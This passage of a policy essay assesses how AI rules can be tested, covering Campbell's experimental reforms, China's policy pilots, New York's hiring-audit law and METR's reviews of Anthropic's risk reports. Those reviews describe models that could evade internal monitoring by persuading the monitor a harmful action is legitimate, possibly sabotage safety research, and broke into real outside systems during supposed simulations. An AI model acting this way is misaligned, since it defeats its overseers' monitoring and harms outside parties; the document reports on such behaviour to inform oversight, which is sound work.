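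A few errors are more likely than none, so the choice of cut-off matters. Suppose the state let the system move on if doctors found no more than two wrong prescriptions in the first 100. A system that got 5% of prescriptions wrong would still pass about 12% of the time. With a cut-off of ten after 500 patients, it would almost never pass.

Doctors disagree with one another, so a disagreement between the doctor and the AI does not always mean the AI made an error. If two doctors would choose different treatments for 15% of these patients, a system that doctors overrule in 10% of cases may be doing well. Utah could measure how often doctors disagree by having a second doctor assess some of the patients independently. It would help if those doctors decided before seeing the system's prescription, because people tend to accept a ready-made answer.

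The weekly sample, by contrast, has to catch a system that gets worse after an update. Suppose the sample contains 20 patients and the error rate rises from 1% to 3%. Over ten weeks, doctors would expect to find about six errors instead of two. If they raised an alarm at five errors, they would catch the change about 70% of the time, with a false alarm in about 5% of ten-week periods without a change. They would therefore often need more than two months to notice that errors had tripled, while the system went on prescribing for everyone outside the sample. Returning to full review for the first 100 patients after each major update would shorten that delay considerably.

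## Laws written as experiments, and whether governments use the results

Utah and the EU have both written testing into their laws, but a test is of little use if the officials who run it cannot risk learning that a rule has failed. The American psychologist Donald Campbell explained in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that many cannot, because politicians usually promote a reform as if it were certain to succeed. A clear negative result would then embarrass them, so a vague one is safer. Campbell called officials in this position "trapped administrators".

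Experimental administrators, in Campbell's terms, commit to addressing a problem rather than to a particular solution. They announce that the problem is serious, that they will try policy A, and that they will move to policy B if A has brought no significant improvement after five years. If A fails, they have still done what they promised. The 2025 drafts of California's SB 813 instead declared an untried type of certifier better than traditional regulation.

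Campbell also gave trapped administrators mock advice on getting a good evaluation for a bad programme. They should collect testimonials from grateful participants, ideally named ones who still depend on the agency. They should compare people who finished a training course with people who dropped out, since those who finish tend to be more determined anyway. An AI agency could do much the same by surveying the developers its verifiers had approved.

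Honest officials can mislead themselves too. Connecticut had a record 324 road deaths in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff cracked down on speeding. The next year there were 284, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But road deaths vary from year to year, and the year after a record is usually better even if nobody does anything. Campbell found that the fall was barely larger than those in several other years. Deaths did keep falling after 1956, which they had not done before, so Campbell concluded that the crackdown had some benefit. Governments often set up AI oversight after an alarming incident, and the following year will probably have fewer incidents whether or not the new body works.

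### Ways to write a test into a law

Lawmakers who regulate a technology early know little about its effects, while those who wait may find it too entrenched to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* (de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2022) presents experiments as a way out. The report came from the think tank Demos Helsinki and Meta's Open Loop programme, and Meta has an interest in flexible rules. It concedes that governments have been slow to take up experimental lawmaking and have tended to use it after the critical period of innovation had passed.

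An experimental clause lets an authority depart from the usual rules for a limited time, place or group in order to learn something. Finland passed a special act to test a basic income, and in 2017 and 2018 it paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month without conditions. *Tracing the Evolutionary Path of Experimental Law* (Flückiger 2024) lists experimental legislation in this strict sense separately from sunset laws and temporary regulations. The distinction is useful because a temporary rule can expire without anyone testing it.

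A sunset clause makes a failed rule easier to remove, because the rule expires unless legislators renew it, but it gives them no evidence of whether the rule worked. Sixteen surveillance powers in America's Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal. Both outcomes were political, and no trial had measured what the powers achieved.

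A mandatory review has the opposite weakness. It requires a report, but the law stays in force whatever the report concludes. Connecticut combined the two tools in its pilot of AI verifiers, so the legislature will get an evaluation before the scheme expires. This is better than either tool alone, although the evaluation will probably be weak.

Introducing a reform in stages can also provide a comparison group. China tested a reform that cut the paperwork for new firms in 24 cities and regions, in three waves from 2015, and extended it nationwide in 2018. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) reports that the test sites were mostly in the developed coastal regions and provincial capitals, so places still waiting for the reform were poor comparisons for those that already had it. Governments can rarely introduce a reform everywhere at once, so Campbell had recommended drawing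 lots to decide the order.

Random assignment goes further by giving different people or firms different rules. The American law professors Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin argue in *Randomizing Law* (2011) that governments should use it much more widely. They want agencies to consider a randomised trial as routinely as they weigh costs and benefits, and to publish a "randomization impact statement" when they adopt a policy.

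The professors point to one exception in financial regulation, a test of limits on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling for about 1,000 companies' shares. It chose them by taking every third name from a ranked list, which is almost as good as choosing at random. The commission found little reason to keep the restriction and abolished it for all shares in 2007. In 2010, after the financial crisis, it introduced a narrower version. The experiment took place in fairly calm markets, so it could not show how the restriction would work in a panic. Similarly, a trial of AI verifiers in a year without serious incidents could not show how well they would work during one.

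Abramowicz and colleagues also suggest that legislators could agree in advance that a trial's result will decide the law. Politicians who disagree about a policy's effects might both accept this, because each side expects to win. If one side refused, others could suspect that its stated predictions were not the real reason for its position. Congress came close to this in 2003, when it ordered randomised trials of programmes in which nurses advised chronically ill Medicare patients by telephone. The law specified the improvements in care, patient satisfaction and cost that would justify expansion. The trials did not show them, and Medicare let the programmes end.

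That kind of rule works best when the outcome is hard to manipulate. Medicare could measure costs from its own payment records. But if an AI verification scheme expanded automatically once verifiers reported enough faults, the verifiers would have a reason to report trivial ones.

### Is it fair to give people different rules?

People in the same situation normally expect the same law to apply to them. If a lottery selects one AI company for an audit but not its closest rival, only the audited company bears the cost. The rival's customers, who never agreed to take part, go without whatever protection the audit provides.

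A law written as an experiment treats participants differently from others, but the difference can be small and temporary. Finland's guidance on drafting such laws, Finlex's *Requirement of proportionality*, allows differences as long as they are not unreasonable. Staggered introduction meets that condition more easily than a permanent exemption does.

Campbell argued that governments already treat places differently when they choose pilot sites, that the public probably assumes lobbying strongly influences the choice, and that a lottery among eligible places would be fairer. Campbell also suggested letting the usual lobbying decide which places were eligible, then drawing lots between matched pairs. This argument is persuasive when officials do not know which rule is better. It fails once they have good evidence that one group is in danger, so a trial plan should state what would end the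 lottery early.

Existing practice is arguably less fair than the law professors' proposal. Abramowicz and colleagues observe that most randomised policy trials have tested services for poor people or the treatment of offenders, and that such trials almost never change the rights and duties of ordinary citizens or companies. A trial of audit rules for large AI developers would put some of the burden of experimentation on organisations that can easily bear it.

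Poor design also weakens the legal case for an experiment. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that poor design has both methodological and legal consequences. Unequal treatment is hard to justify as necessary for learning if the experiment could never have taught anyone much.

The American welfare reform trials suggest that randomised trials can be practical on a large scale, although opponents sometimes argue otherwise. The research organisation MDRC recounts in *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* that evaluators first thought success depended on small scale, tight operational control and strong financial incentives, but learned from experience that it did not.

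### Forty years of policy experiments in China

China has tested policies on a larger scale than any other country. Since the 1980s its central government has tried out policies in selected places, often in several waves, before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. Wang and Yang identified 633 such experiments, started by 98 central ministries and commissions, in 19,812 official documents from 1980 to 2020. About 54% became national policy. The government explicitly cancelled few of the rest, and most stopped spreading without any announcement.

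China's main planning agency instructs ministries to pick representative test sites. To check whether they did, the study compared income per person in the test sites and in places that did not take part, using figures from the year before each experiment. The test sites were richer on average in 80.7% of experiments, compared with about half expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in about half of the experiments, compared with a tenth expected if sites were chosen at random.

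Starting in richer places could make sense for complicated policies, because governments there may be more competent. But the bias toward richer places was slightly larger for simple experiments that involved one ministry than for complex ones. It was also larger when the government was unsure whether to adopt the policy, which is when a representative test is most valuable.

Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to the interests of the officials involved. Local leaders who took part in successful experiments were 22.3% more likely to win promotion, while those in failed ones had no such advantage. Leaders with better promotion prospects took part in more experiments. After a new minister took office, provinces where that minister had once worked received 28.8% more of the ministry's experiments. Sites were closer to representative when the central government assigned them than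 when places could volunteer.

Local governments also tried harder during the experiments, spending about 5% more in the relevant area of their budgets. The increase was larger where leaders had more to gain from promotion. Places that adopted a policy only when it went national did not raise their spending in the same way.

The central government could have allowed for all this when it judged the results, so the researchers looked for events that would improve an experiment's results without making the policy any better. One was a rise in a county's income from land sales, which they estimated from its terrain and national interest rates. Doubling that income made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. Another was a change of local leader during the experiment. If the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger, the chance of national adoption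 rose by 7.1 percentage points.

These effects are small compared with an overall adoption rate of 54%, so most decisions must have depended on other things. But they show that officials sometimes mistook luck and effort for a good policy. After national adoption, places that resembled the test sites gained more economically than other places, so policies chosen this way tended to favour richer regions.

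Wang and Yang also estimated that the effects on economic growth were 74% smaller outside the test sites, or 85% smaller after allowing for the choice of sites and the leaders' incentives. It is odd that the gap widens after accounting for two of its causes, and the figures would make more sense as the share of the effect that survived. The effects shrank under either reading, but I would not use these figures to adjust the results of a pilot elsewhere.

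One reform had worse results as the test widened. In the early 2000s, provinces began to finance some counties directly instead of through cities. The first counties were much richer than average, and their economies benefited. Poorer counties joined later and did worse. The researchers estimate that extending the reform to the whole country would have had no net effect, with some counties gaining and others losing. The government ended the experiment in 2015, after it had reached 1,246 counties, and did not adopt the reform nationally.

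The data leave out local trials that never received central approval, and the study does not show that China would have done better without experiments. The published version of *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) kept the three main findings on site selection, extra effort and the central government's imperfect reading of the results. The number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports that tighter central control since 2013 has reduced local adaptation of policies, often at an economic cost.

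An American state agency that hopes other states will copy its AI scheme has a reason to give a pilot its best staff, as do officials elsewhere whose promotions depend on a central government. Outsiders could allow for this if the agency published how much money and staff time it spent on each verifier.

### Which tested measures do governments keep?

In China, promising results at least influenced national policy. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) found a weaker link between results and policy in American cities. It covers 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran with a nudge unit between 2015 and 2019, mostly of small changes to letters and emails. The researchers asked every city department involved whether it still used the version it had tested.

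Cities kept only 27% of the changes they tested, although conditions for keeping them were close to ideal. The changes were inexpensive, city staff had helped design them, and lawyers and managers had cleared them before the trial.

| Trials | Share the city kept |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect was negative | 25% |
| Estimated effect was positive but not significant | 25% |
| Estimated effect was positive and significant | 30% |
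| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| City's contact for the trial still worked there | 33% |
| Trial created a new letter or email | 12% |
| Trial changed a letter or email the city already sent | 67% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption, and rates did not differ significantly even between the trials with the smallest and largest effects. Adoption depended mainly on whether the city was already sending the message. If it was, staff only had to change the wording. If the trial had created a new message, somebody had to decide to keep sending it, and usually nobody did. Academics and nudge-unit staff had expected adoption to be 11 percentage points higher for existing messages, but it was 55 points higher.

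The researchers found the same gap between departments within a single city, which is some evidence against the explanation that departments already sending letters were simply better organised. They also found it for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and concluded that inertia was the main cause. City employees who answered a survey said that priority from their leaders would help most, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful things. The trials improved their targeted outcomes by an average of about 0.9 percentage points, but would have improved them by 2.7 if cities had kept every measure that worked.

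Inertia also fits what happened in Gujarat, where factories had been filing audits for more than a decade before the trial of better ones, so the regulator could change an existing routine. By the same reasoning, Illinois could fairly easily adopt a tested improvement to its annual AI audits, such as unannounced rechecks, while Connecticut would have to renew an entire scheme. But inertia can also keep bad rules in place, and the cities kept a quarter of the measures that had apparently made things worse.

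A new oversight body is much more visible than a reworded parking notice. That visibility could help get the results used, because leaders are more likely to pay attention, or it could turn the results into a political fight.

### How officials and voters take bad news

Campbell believed that officials avoid clear results because they fear the consequences. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) tested how officials and voters respond to a disappointing trial. They began with a real one, in which the Illinois State Treasurer's Office emailed 150,000 people about college savings accounts. Many states promote these accounts with small cash deposits. The emails offered nothing, $10, $50 or $100 for opening an account, and 0, 1, 11 and 9 people did so, respectively.

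The researchers call this a null result. If the groups were the same size, a difference of 11 to 0 is unlikely to be luck, so the money probably did persuade a few people. But fewer than one recipient in 3,000 responded even to the larger offers, so the campaign failed in practical terms.

Before the full trial's results came out, 143 people who work on state savings programmes and similar schemes took a survey about a pilot with 7,500 emails. On average they expected 5% of the people offered no money to open an account, but only one of 1,875 had. Half of the officials then learned the true results. When asked to divide an imaginary $100,000, that half sensibly put less towards expanding or repeating the scheme and more towards trials of something else.

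Briscese and List nevertheless report signs that the bad news put officials off experiments in general. Officials who had seen the results rated their interest in a meeting about joint research at 60 out of 100, against 67 for the others. They were also less likely to click on links to learn more about trials (4% against 11%). Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with groups of about 70 people, the second amounts to roughly three people against eight. A summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute states that the results led policymakers to question the scientific approach in general, but these figures are too weak to support that claim.

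The evidence on voters is firmer. In a survey of 1,200 Americans, 59% supported using randomised trials to evaluate policy, and learning about the failed pilot did not change that. It did lower their trust in the agency's competence and integrity. A short explanation of why disappointing results are valuable partly restored trust in its competence but not in its integrity. Officials who avoid publishing failures may therefore be right to expect a loss of public trust.

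Briscese and List (2026) set out a plan in May for a follow-up with the same title. They will survey 100 to 300 state officials to find out whether they dislike experiments or only doubt the particular study. Some officials will see the disappointing results with an explanation of why the study is reliable. If the explanation makes no difference, dislike of experiments is more likely than doubt about the study. Participants will also choose between a free evaluation of one of their own programmes and a $1,000 donation to charity, with a real prize at stake.

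If an agency loses trust by publishing a failure, someone else can publish it more easily. Connecticut's university institute could do that for the state's pilot. Announcing a second policy in advance, as Campbell suggested, might also reduce the loss of trust, but neither survey tested this.

### The AI Act as a permanent experiment

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to build learning into an AI law. *Testbed Europe* (2026), published on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, argues that the Act both regulates experiments and creates the institutions that decide where they take place and whose knowledge counts. Reports on the Act's regulatory sandboxes must recommend changes to the law where relevant. As adopted in 2024, the Act also required the Commission to consider each year whether to amend the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole law by August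 2029 and every four years after that.

According to the blog, this "perpetual experimentation" suggests that the Act is less stable than people would like to believe. Companies that build AI systems for hospitals or employers plan several years ahead and may delay spending on compliance if they expect the rules to change. People with a complaint about an AI system also need to know which rules protect them.

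Ranchordás answers a similar objection to temporary laws in general in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), arguing that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary if laws are to keep up with society, and that people get more certainty in the long run as a result. An AI law that nobody may revise could become useless quite quickly, and legislators would then have to replace it in a hurry.

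The EU's record suggests that instability can also come from changing rules before anyone has tried them. The July 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems only days before they were due to start. No company had yet had to follow those duties, so nobody could have learned from experience whether they were too strict or too lenient. Companies could have planned more easily for a scheduled review with published criteria. Those that prepared early have now seen that waiting would have cost them nothing, and some will probably wait again before the new deadlines.

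The Act is also weak as an experiment because it requires plenty of reports but creates hardly any comparison groups. Each duty starts on the same day for every company it covers. The high-risk duties do start in two stages, in December 2027 for systems with uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. But a recruitment tool and a medical device differ in so many ways that comparing them would reveal little about the duties. The Commission could learn much more by taking a group of similar recruitment tools and starting the duties eight months later for some of them, chosen at random. It has already granted that delay to a whole category of products.

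## What is known about AI audits, reviews and public panels

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have yet to start, but governments and companies already check AI in several other ways. New York City requires audits of hiring software, developers invite outsiders to review their safety claims, California collects incident reports, and some companies have asked members of the public for advice. Hardly any of these mechanisms began with a comparison group, so most of the evidence is about whether people carried them out, and much less is about whether they changed behavior or reduced harm.

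### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or sorts people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The test compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it passes 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women to the next stage. Their selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 22.5 divided by 30, or 0.75. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it, although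 other laws against discrimination still apply.

With so few candidates, the ratio is also unreliable. A fair tool that passes 30% of each sex would, by chance, give men or women a ratio below 0.8 about one time in seven. A strict pass mark would therefore fail some fair tools unless auditors had much more data.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) was the first large check on compliance. For the study, 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers' websites as job applicants would, and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

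The other 373 employers published no audit, but they did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such software, may have decided that the law does not cover its software, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

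Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean hiring tools in New York treat groups fairly equally, but employers with bad results also had the most reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. The published audits are a selected sample, like the published nudge trials described earlier.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, released an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection for its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the state's auditors found 17 instances of possible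 non-compliance among 32 companies, while the department had found one.

If the department's one case was among the 17, the department caught about 6% of them. Even allowing for the small sample, its detection rate was probably below 30%. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, since the null compliance problem affects government auditors too. Still, this back-check on a regulator had a similar result to the one in Gujarat, where independent measurements found far more violations than the official reports showed.

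Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department rarely looked for violations on its own initiative. Complaints are a poor substitute because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved in the decision. The department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Repeating the review of 32 companies in a year or two would show whether enforcement has improved, at little cost.

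The comptroller later audited the city's own use of AI. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office responded that its March report had listed a record number of tools. Agencies may be using more AI or only reporting it more fully, and there is no way to tell which from a list they compile themselves.

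The evidence on whether employers and the city carried out Local Law 144 is fairly good, and it is discouraging. The studies do not measure whether employers fixed or dropped biased tools, or whether hiring became fairer. Low compliance also makes those effects hard to detect. For example, if 5% of employers published an audit, and audits raised the share of jobs going to a disadvantaged group by two percentage points at those employers, the citywide average would rise by a tenth of a point, which no realistic study could detect.

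### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

A bias audit checks one kind of harm with one formula, but an auditor of a frontier developer would have to consider many possible dangers, and most of the evidence is inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with secure access to confidential information should verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. They would look at whole companies, because a model can do harm even if only the developer's staff use it.

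The proposal has four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The peak of current practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | A more complete view of the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
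| 3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Unless methods improve quickly, auditors working under the audit laws that take effect in 2028 will not be able to rule out that a developer has misled them. They also depend on tests of AI models that often fail to predict how the models perform in real use (Tiedrich, 2026, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*).

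Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire when one of those assumptions stops being true. If a developer releases a major model every two months, an annual audit that examines only the newest model describes the latest one for two months of the year. Annual audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions about safety.

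The paper also recommends studies of audit quality and a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if demand for audits grew. That is no reason to reject the proposal, which calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest. But the proposal is still a design for an institution and has no results yet.

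Academic research on AI audits is at a similar stage. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents to find audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, or how it works with its surroundings. They kept 58. About two thirds of these were concepts or proposals, not applications of an existing method. (The results section gives 65.5%, which is 38 of the 58, and the discussion rounds this up to "over 66%".)

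Their interest in this kind of audit comes from aviation. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, after Boeing had updated control software without adequate review and had not trained pilots to deal with its errors. Aviation normally requires independent auditors, a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system wherever a fault could involve the whole system. Judged by the same conditions, AI audits do badly:

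- Most of the 58 documents describe audits without an external, independent auditor, and nearly three quarters use an internal approach.
- Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification.
- Between them, they use more than 28 approaches to assess 33 different qualities.

Some studies also measured less than their titles suggested. One, meant to audit systems for diagnosing skin cancer, measured only the accuracy of the underlying models. That figure does not reflect whether doctors trust wrong answers or ignore right ones.

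Davis and colleagues searched academic databases in November 2024, so their review misses everything from the past two years and probably much of the work that companies and consultancies do privately. About a third of the documents concern healthcare, and fewer than 30% concern generative or general-purpose AI. They also chose not to judge whether each audit achieved its aims. Their figures therefore describe the state of the research in 2024 and don't measure how often audits find faults.

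### One outside review of a risk report

Some developers have let outsiders check their work without waiting for a law. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it makes its case for how dangerous its models are, and has invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to review parts of them. The August 2026 report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of 15 July.

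Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section's argument for METR on 20 October. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. The Japanese journalist Akinai (2026) describes their findings in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

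That doubt greatly reduces what the report's conclusion is worth. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a report will call a low risk low 95% of the time. If the methods would also call a high risk low 5% of the time, reading "low" cuts the reader's estimate from 10% to 0.6%. If they would do so 60% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 7%. (These figures are invented.)

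The reviewers gave specific reasons for their doubt. Anthropic had used a test of how well its models can conceal things to estimate whether they could evade the company's internal monitoring. The reviewers considered the test inadequate because it left out some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Real incidents had since involved tactics of this kind. One incident also matched a type of hidden misalignment that the report had called unlikely, which weakened the argument that similar cases would be rare.

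The confidential version of the report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After seeing them, the reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker, and two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, than the public version suggested. Anyone who had only the redacted report would have reached a more reassuring conclusion, and Illinois officials may be in that position under their state's new law.

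Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, so they could not watch the monitoring system operate or follow a model through training. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the redacted items, to have people attack the whole monitoring system to find gaps, and to add to its list of risks the possibility that AI could undermine the company's own safety decisions. Anyone can check over the next year whether Anthropic acts on these requests.

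This single review covered one section of one company's report. It is good evidence that a competent outsider can find weaknesses in a developer's reasoning within a few weeks, but it cannot show how often reviewers would miss something serious or how a company would behave if it had not invited them.

### More access, fewer published details

METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026 it also ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The next table compares four reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports.

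| Review | What the reviewers had | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| METR, May, on AI that automates research | The report and other confidential material | The report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk |
| SecureBio, July, on chemical and biological weapons | The unredacted report, 110 further pages and answers to more than 70 questions | Agreed with Anthropic's assessment |
| METR, October, on misalignment | The internal report only | Agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limits |
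| METR, November, on AI that automates research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The May review exists in two versions. METR wrote the second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and still found that the argument fell short. This adds to the original version (METR, 2026) because it suggests that the problem went beyond wording.

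In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Akinai reports that the six-member team has company hardware and office space, and can see almost everything that Anthropic's own risk staff can. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve anything they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may remove certain types of information, and the evaluators may say whether they think the removals were justified. METR's team is in the highest tier, which has the same publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic makes the final decision on what it can remove.

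In its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it was not free to discuss. The finding about the early warning threshold is in a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

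Anthropic removed nothing from the October reviewers' text, but they had seen only one document. The November reviewers saw far more, and the public can check less of their reasoning. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, since a company can avoid them by showing reviewers very little. METR also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for readers to judge how much to rely on the conclusions.

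The clearest sign that an outside review can change what a company does comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In July, after searching about 141,000 records, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

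Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The wider search found all four known incidents, but by the rule used earlier for successful pilots, four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. The engineers also knew about these four incidents in advance.

The fourth incident is close to a smoking gun in the sense used earlier, because the company says it was preparing material for METR when it found the missing records. It also suggests that a review can be useful before the reviewer has read anything, because someone assembling evidence for an outsider may notice what is missing.

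*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough for this role. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. It is also much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Gyges considers the lack of independence the most serious problem, but also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but banks cannot dismiss their examiners.

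METR's record is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to say that a report did not support its conclusion. It doesn't address the point about power, because no review so far has required Anthropic to delay a product or give up a large contract, and nobody knows what either side would do if one did.

Who pays the evaluators is a further difficulty. METR was not paid for its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. But Akinai reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations. The company says it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or the government, but neither arrangement exists yet. Paying auditors from a central pool was one of the four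 parts of Gujarat's successful audit reform.

Other developers are following at different speeds. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors good choices but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. If developers offer very different access, differences between their reviews will reflect that access as much as the companies' safety.

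### Safety frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

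*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), looks at the law about a year after it passed and describes it as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons for them, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with similar frameworks.

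They consider the law a critical first step but list several gaps. California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate AI, must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and will have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Many details remain open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should prioritise incident reports.

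The report is a guide to carrying out the law, so it does not estimate how much safer California has become. Its writers also have interests in the subject. Singer helped write the 2025 California report that proposed this approach. After finishing work on the Carnegie report, one contributor joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another joined Anthropic. They know the subject well, but people who did not help design the law should evaluate its effects.

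Anyone can see whether a company has published a voluntary framework, but it is harder to tell whether the company follows it, and earlier research found that outsiders had rarely checked. METR's reviews suggest that such checks can add a lot, because the important weaknesses were in evidence that the public version left out.

The number of incident reports depends on how hard people look for incidents. Suppose developers have 50 serious incidents in one year and detect 20% of them, so they report 10. The next year they have 40 incidents and detect half, so they report 20. Reports have doubled even though serious incidents have fallen by a fifth. To interpret the figures, the state would also need to know how many records each company searched and how. Details such as Anthropic's wider search after the fourth incident would help.

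SB 53's definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. It may not cover a model that enters another company's system without hurting anyone, even though a regulator would want that warning. The 15-day limit also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August, so a deadline of this kind would have made little difference to how soon anyone knew.

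Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the reports without naming companies. The first summary will show whether developers are reporting anything, but without names, readers cannot tell a careful company that reports many small problems from a careless one that has many.

### Public panels and assemblies

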